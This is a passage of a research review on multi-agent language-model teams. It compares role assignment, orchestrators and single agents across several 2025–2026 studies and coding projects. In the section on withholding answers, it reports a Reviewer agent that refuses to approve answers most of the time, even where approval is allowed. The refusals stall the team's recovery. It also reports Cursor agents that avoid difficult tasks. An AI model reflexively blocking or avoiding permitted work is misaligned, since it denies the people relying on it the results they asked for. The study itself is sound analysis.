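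Avalon-M1, another trained system from 2026, has a chief executive agent that writes roles, hires up to eight specialists and can fire them. According to Jha and colleagues, all its agents learn from one collective score, and the system penalises a team that hires fewer agents than its budget allows. The penalty discourages working alone, but it also encourages hiring agents the team doesn't need. Jha and colleagues avoid this in s³ by fixing the team size and rewarding only the best answer.

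Jha and colleagues also report that a single agent given the same number of tokens and more time to reason recovered about three fifths of Avalon-M1's gain. The organisation itself therefore accounts for at most about two fifths, and possibly less, because the single agent had not trained on the same tasks. Avalon-M1 is a rival to Jha and colleagues' system, and their own comparisons do not include a trained orchestrator.

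Running many agents at once does not ensure that work finishes sooner. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on eight kinds of task. Each model had to delegate, because it could not use tools or answer the question itself. Kimi K2.5 ran the most sub-agents at once, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved at least as much time with slightly fewer, and Gemini 3 Flash saved the most with a moderate number.

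Kimi K2.5 averaged 32.8 for accuracy, compared with 50.5 for GPT-5.4, the best orchestrator in the test. The models did worst at combining the sub-agents' results into one answer, a job that grows with every agent the orchestrator adds.

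## Language-model teams with and without role prompts

The agents in these teams have not trained together. A developer takes several copies of a trained model, gives each one written instructions (a prompt), and lets the copies read one another's work. The prompt can assign a role, for example by telling an agent to plan a solution and leave the calculations to a teammate. If it doesn't, each agent picks a role when it reads the task.

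A role that an agent picks this way isn't emergent in the strict sense, because it doesn't come from reward-driven learning. Language-model teams matter because removing an assigned role takes a few prompt edits and no new training, so a researcher can directly compare the same model on the same tasks with and without roles. The experiments with ROMA, RODE and s³ had no such control.

### Choosing roles in turn

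Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared protocols for dividing up roles within a team, across more than 20,000 runs with eight models. Under Coordinator, one agent reads the task and assigns every agent a role, and they all work at the same time. Under Sequential, agents act in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of those before it, then picks its own role or sits the task out. Under Broadcast, all agents announce their intended roles, read the announcements and then decide. Under Shared, all agents choose at once, knowing only which roles their teammates had in earlier tasks.

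| Protocol | Who picks the roles | Model calls for $N$ agents | Steps in sequence, 16 agents | Quality, 8 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent | $N+1$ | 2 | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent in turn | $N$ | 16 | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | Each agent, after announcements | $2N$ | 2 | 0.510 |
| Shared | Each agent, all at once | $N$ | 1 | 0.503 |

To measure quality, a language model scores each answer from 1 to 4 on each of accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and Dochkina divides the sum by 16. In this pilot, with GPT-4.1-mini on the two harder task levels, Sequential beat Shared by 44%. In a second experiment, with 16 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 on multi-stage planning tasks, Sequential beat Coordinator by 14% (0.875 against 0.767). With DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, the gain in the same test was about 12%.

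Shared did badly because identical agents that choose at the same moment tend to duplicate one another's roles. Broadcast used twice as many calls and barely improved on Shared. Dochkina's explanation is that agents can change their announced intentions before the final decision, so two agents that have announced the same role may both switch. Acting in order avoids the clash, but the designer has to supply the order.

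The 14% gain is harder to interpret because Sequential and Coordinator differ both in who picks the roles and in what the agents can read. Coordinator's agents work in parallel and cannot build on one another's work, while the last of 16 Sequential agents can read up to 15 finished contributions before it starts. Dochkina attributes the result to this information. A team that worked in the same order with assigned roles would separate the two effects, but none of the four protocols does this. Free choice of role may therefore account for little of the gain.

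A smaller test varied the roles more directly, with eight agents that either chose their own roles or had fixed ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, a gain of 3.5%. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free choice and 0.574 with fixed roles, a loss of 9.6%. Dochkina concludes that only sufficiently capable models benefit from organising themselves. Two models are weak evidence for a capability threshold, and the differences are only about 0.3 and 0.9 points out of 16. GLM-5 agents also chose their own roles under Sequential, where they beat the GLM-5 Coordinator team by 12%. The model may be able to choose a sensible role when it can see what its teammates have already done.

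Over ten tasks, 16 Claude agents took 115 differently named roles, and each agent generally changed role from one task to the next. Dochkina argues that fixed roles copy a human limitation, since a language model can switch from architect to analyst without penalty. The number of role names may exaggerate the variety, though, because a "security analyst" and a "security reviewer" can do the same work.

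All the tasks were synthetic, and the scores depend on the judge. Dochkina warns that a model judge may prefer long answers, which could favour a protocol where each agent adds to earlier agents' work.

### From 8 agents to 256

Dochkina also reports that quality held steady up to 256 agents. The evidence comes from two series of runs, both with GPT-4.1-mini.

| Agents | Fixed roles | Self-chosen roles, easiest tasks |
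|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.954 | – |
| 16 | 0.952 | – |
| 32 | 0.955 | – |
| 64 | 0.949 | 0.964 |
| 128 | – | 0.958 |
| 256 | – | 0.967 |

Quality also stayed flat with fixed roles, so the result does not favour either approach. The two scores for 64 agents are not comparable because the judge changed between the series.

The scaling test with up to 256 agents used tasks with three to five steps in a single field, such as reviewing the security of one software interface. Such a task has too little work for 256 agents, and about 45% of them did not take part. The scores were also close to the maximum of 1. In another experiment, with 32 and 64 agents, quality fell from 0.986 on the easiest tasks to 0.614 on the hardest, where interests conflict and information is missing. A scaling test on the hardest tasks would have been more informative.

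The cost figures are less favourable than the sub-linear scaling described in the paper's summary. According to the paper's discussion, 256 agents cost 4.6 times as much as 64, slightly more than the fourfold increase in team size. In the fixed-role series, reported token use rose only from 3,164 with eight agents to 3,537 with 64. If the second figure covered the whole team, each agent would have used about 55 tokens, too few for a useful contribution. The figures are more likely averages per agent, in which case the team's total grew about ninefold.

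The largest run probably didn't use Sequential, the protocol that performed best in the comparison. Four times as many agents acting one after another should take about four times as long, but the time rose only from 10.9 to 13.0 minutes. The amount of reading also grows quickly under Sequential. If every agent contributes and reads all earlier contributions, 16 agents read 120 contributions in total and 256 agents read 32,640. Dochkina suggests having small groups take turns, with the members of each group acting in parallel. Groups of 16 would cut 256 steps to 16, but the members of each group would again choose at the same time.

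### Deleting the role prompts

Yang, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Division of Labor*, removed the roles from a common kind of team and kept almost everything else the same. In the original team, a Planner breaks a problem into steps, an Executor carries them out and a Reviewer criticises the result. The same model plays all three roles, for up to six rounds. If the Reviewer approves an answer, the team submits it to an evaluator that has the solution. The evaluator ends the run if the answer is right and otherwise returns a hint.

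In the role-free team, all three agents receive the same prompt to work on the problem together and each give their current best answer. The order of turns, the number of calls and the evaluator stay the same. Yang and colleagues measured how often all three agents worked as separate solvers, each stating its own final answer in the first round. The table gives the results on competition mathematics.

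| Model | All three answer, with roles | All three answer, without roles | Accuracy of first submitted answer without roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31B | 0.000 | 0.976 | Unchanged |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.120 | 0.846 | 5 points higher |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.000 | 0.872 | About the same |

The role prompts produced specialisation. Most of the change came from the Planner, whose prompt forbids it to state a final answer. The role-free prompt asks for an answer, so part of the change is due to the different instructions.

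The specialisation did not improve the first answer. Yang and colleagues point out that all three agents are the same model, so solving the problem as the Planner adds no new ability. They suggest that gpt-oss-120b may have done better without roles because its solutions vary between attempts, which gives three solvers more chances to be right. They didn't test this explanation.

### The right to withhold an answer

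Roles did make teams less likely to recover from a wrong first answer. With gemma-4, the role-free team later solved 61% of the problems it had first got wrong, compared with 22% for the team with roles. Of the 236 problems that both teams first got wrong, 89 were later solved only by the role-free team and 4 only by the team with roles. The role-free team also recovered more often with the other two models and on a second set of problems from college science.

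The cause was largely the Reviewer's power to withhold an answer. On the problems it first got wrong, the gemma-4 team with roles submitted an average of 1.27 answers, against 3.20 for the role-free team. In 84 of 316 such cases it submitted nothing and used up its rounds without any feedback from the evaluator.

The prompt told the Reviewer not to approve an answer in the round after a failure, but that rule covered only 19% of its refusals. More than half came before the team had submitted anything. In later rounds where the Reviewer was free to approve, it refused 75% of the time, compared with 4% for the third agent of the role-free team. Yang and colleagues think an agent told to criticise will look for flaws.

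They tested this by keeping every role prompt but submitting the team's answer in every round, whatever the Reviewer decided. On 400 problems, the recovery rate rose from 0.198 to 0.613. The role-free team's rate on the same problems was 0.549, which did not differ from 0.613 in the paired test. The division of labour did not change, so the harm came from the Reviewer's control over submission. This was a single exploratory run with one model.

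Another analysis stopped each role-free run once it had received as many verdicts as the team with roles. The recovery rate was then only 0.009 higher with roles. After correcting a flaw in how the software recorded answers, the difference was 0.029 and statistically significant. The comparison is coarse because a run that stops after one failure has no chance to recover, but it provides no evidence that roles make a team worse at using each piece of feedback.

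The evaluator also makes frequent submission worthwhile, because it has the right answer, is free to use and ends the run at the first success. If every check needed a human expert or a laboratory test, a cautious Reviewer would save money. The results on the science problems are consistent with this, since the Reviewer there almost always approved at least one answer and the role-free team's advantage was smaller.

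A control in Yang and colleagues' study shows how a role experiment can mislead. The team with roles receives the evaluator's hints through a slot in each role prompt, so deleting the prompts also deletes the hints. When the researchers removed both, gemma-4 recovered on only 5% of failed problems, compared with 22% for the team with roles. That comparison alone would have made roles look essential, but the role-free team's rate rose to 61% once it could see the hints.

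They also enforced the roles more strictly. The Planner had to fill in a form with no field for a final answer, and a form with errors went back to the agent that wrote it. Planners then never gave final answers, and Reviewers approved more often. Llama-3.3's recovery rate rose from 0.014 to 0.139. But between 8% and 17% of runs never finished, because the agents used up their allowed corrections. With those runs counted as failures, final accuracy fell by a statistically significant 2.3 percentage points for gemma-4. It fell by 0.5 points for gpt-oss-120b and rose by 1.8 points for Llama-3.3, but neither change was significant.

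### Labels and know-how

A role prompt can contain both a job title, such as "data scientist", and knowledge of how to do the job. Orogat, Rostam and Mansour (2026), in *Architectural Design, Not Only Model Intelligence, Governs Multi-Agent LLM Performance*, tested the two separately. GPT-4o-mini sorted records from several datasets into categories, with or without a professional title and with or without an expert's procedure. The F1 scores below run from 0 to 100, and both false alarms and misses lower them.

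| Dataset | No role | Title "data scientist" | Expert procedure, no title | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WiFi | 37.3 | 37.3 | 67.0 | 66.7 |
| EU-IT | 35.0 | 34.8 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| Yelp | 41.9 | 41.9 | 96.0 | 100.0 |
| Volkert | 65.3 | 65.3 | 94.6 | 95.0 |

Orogat and colleagues found that a role title alone had no effect. The procedure greatly improved scores on three of the four datasets, even without a title. Adding a title to the procedure helped a little on two datasets, but they ran each setup only once. Letting the model write its own plan under a title didn't help, so the benefit seems to depend on knowledge that the model wouldn't have supplied itself. An experiment that finds no benefit from roles may have tested only titles, without a procedure.

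Orogat and colleagues also show that the way a team hands over work can greatly change how much text its model reads. They had the same model plan the same trip with the same four roles in two software frameworks. In the first, where the developer sets the order of steps in advance, the team made four model calls and read 138 tokens. In the second, where the agents delegate to one another as they work, the team made seven calls and read 2,677 tokens, partly because this framework calls the model again after every tool use.

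### Teams and single agents on the same budget

A team with roles can beat a single agent simply because it uses more computation. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried to rule this out by giving every arrangement the same budget of reasoning tokens, about 4,800 per attempt. They tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including web research, financial analysis and software repair.

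| Arrangement | Success rate | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Separate agents, combined results | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Agents that debate as equals | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Orchestrator that divides the task | 46.3% | 27.7 |
| Orchestrator and direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, debating teams and teams with an orchestrator did about as well as one agent but took nearly four times as many turns. Results varied widely by task. In financial analysis, the team with an orchestrator scored 0.631 and the debating team 0.609, while one agent scored 0.349. In that task, agents could study company filings, news and operations separately before anyone combined the findings.

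In a crafting game based on Minecraft, a single agent scored 0.568, the debating team 0.332 and the orchestrator's team 0.282. A single agent can make a stone wall in three moves, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. The orchestrator assigned one agent to the recipe and another to the inventory. Neither role was needed, because the lookup was instant and every agent could see the inventory.

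The debating agents in this experiment argue towards a shared answer and do not choose roles, so the table compares central control with discussion between equals. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents and did not establish whether larger groups would specialise spontaneously.

The token budgets may not have been fully equal. Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens for the single agent as for the orchestrator. Since the success rates were nearly equal, these figures should be nearly the same if total tokens were equal. Kim and colleagues probably matched the tokens that agents use for reasoning but left out some of the tokens they use for coordinating. If so, the comparison favors the teams.

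From the average number of turns, Kim and colleagues fitted a formula for a team of $n$ agents:

$$T = 2.72\,(n + 0.5)^{1.724}$$

The formula predicts about 157 turns for ten agents, so a budget of 4,800 tokens would leave roughly 31 tokens per turn. Kim and colleagues infer that a fixed budget is spread too thinly across more than three or four agents. However, the formula is based on teams of at most four agents, and teams of Gemini 2.0 Flash kept improving as they grew to seven.

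Their most robust finding is that teams help less when one agent already does well. When a single agent's success rate was above about 45%, adding more agents tended to lower the score. A better model can therefore make a team unnecessary on tasks where an earlier model needed one.

Other comparisons with limited budgets also favour single agents. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents matched or beat teams with the same number of thinking tokens on questions that require linking several facts. One of the teams had workers with assigned roles and a final agent that merged their answers. Yang and colleagues cite a similar result by Dylan and colleagues, who found that a team of planner, executor and critic did no better than one agent with the same number of model calls.

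*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* covers six systems in which software designs the team, tested with four models on science questions, mathematics, coding and web research. The systems gained a negligible amount over having one model answer several times and taking the most common answer, and they often cost about ten times as much. The agents often repeated one another's work.

### Coding teams in practice

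Developers who run large teams of coding agents report stronger benefits from assigned roles. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026), Wilson Lin of Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a team that started with equal agents. Each agent checked a shared file, claimed a task and updated its status, and a lock let only one agent change the file at a time. Lin reports that some agents held the lock too long or failed to release it, and that 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

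Removing the lock ended the queue, but the agents still divided the work poorly. They made small, safe changes and avoided difficult tasks, and no agent took responsibility for a whole feature. This resembles Cleanup, where a necessary job goes undone, but these agents earned no reward for picking easy work. No agent had been assigned the hard tasks, and each could find something easier to do.

Cursor then divided the team into planners, which explore the code and create tasks, and workers, which complete the tasks without coordinating with one another. A judge decides at the end of each cycle whether to continue. With this design, hundreds of workers could share one project, and over nearly a week they wrote more than a million lines of code for a web browser. Willison (2026) compares the design to the sub-agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

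Adding roles didn't always help. Cursor added an integrator to check quality and resolve conflicts, but removed it after finding that it caused more delays than it prevented. Workers could already resolve conflicts themselves. Yang and colleagues' Reviewer caused a similar delay, because in both teams work had to pass through one agent before it could move on.

Lin's account is evidence from experience, not from a controlled experiment. Cursor changed its prompts and models as well as its roles, and Lin writes that the prompts mattered more than the models or the surrounding software. The post doesn't compare the final team with a team of equal-status agents that had the same improvements.

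Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes an Anthropic project in which 16 agents wrote a 100,000-line C compiler that could build Linux for three types of processor. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost about $20,000. According to *How Claude Built a C Compiler (with Agent Teams)*, no manager assigned tasks. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, chose the next obvious problem and used lock files to claim it.

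This arrangement worked while there were many separate problems to choose from. Building Linux was one large problem, so all 16 agents ran into the same first bug and wrote overlapping fixes. The developer then gave each agent different files from the Linux code so that they would find different bugs. The agents still had no manager, but the developer now partly determined how they divided the work.

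Appointing a leader also helped earlier, weaker models. In *Embodied LLM Agents Learn to Cooperate in Organized Teams* (2024), teams of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 agents finished their tasks sooner with an appointed leader than with no organisation. The teams with a leader sent only slightly more messages, and sometimes fewer. The leader decided who did what, a decision that Cursor's equal agents had left to chance.
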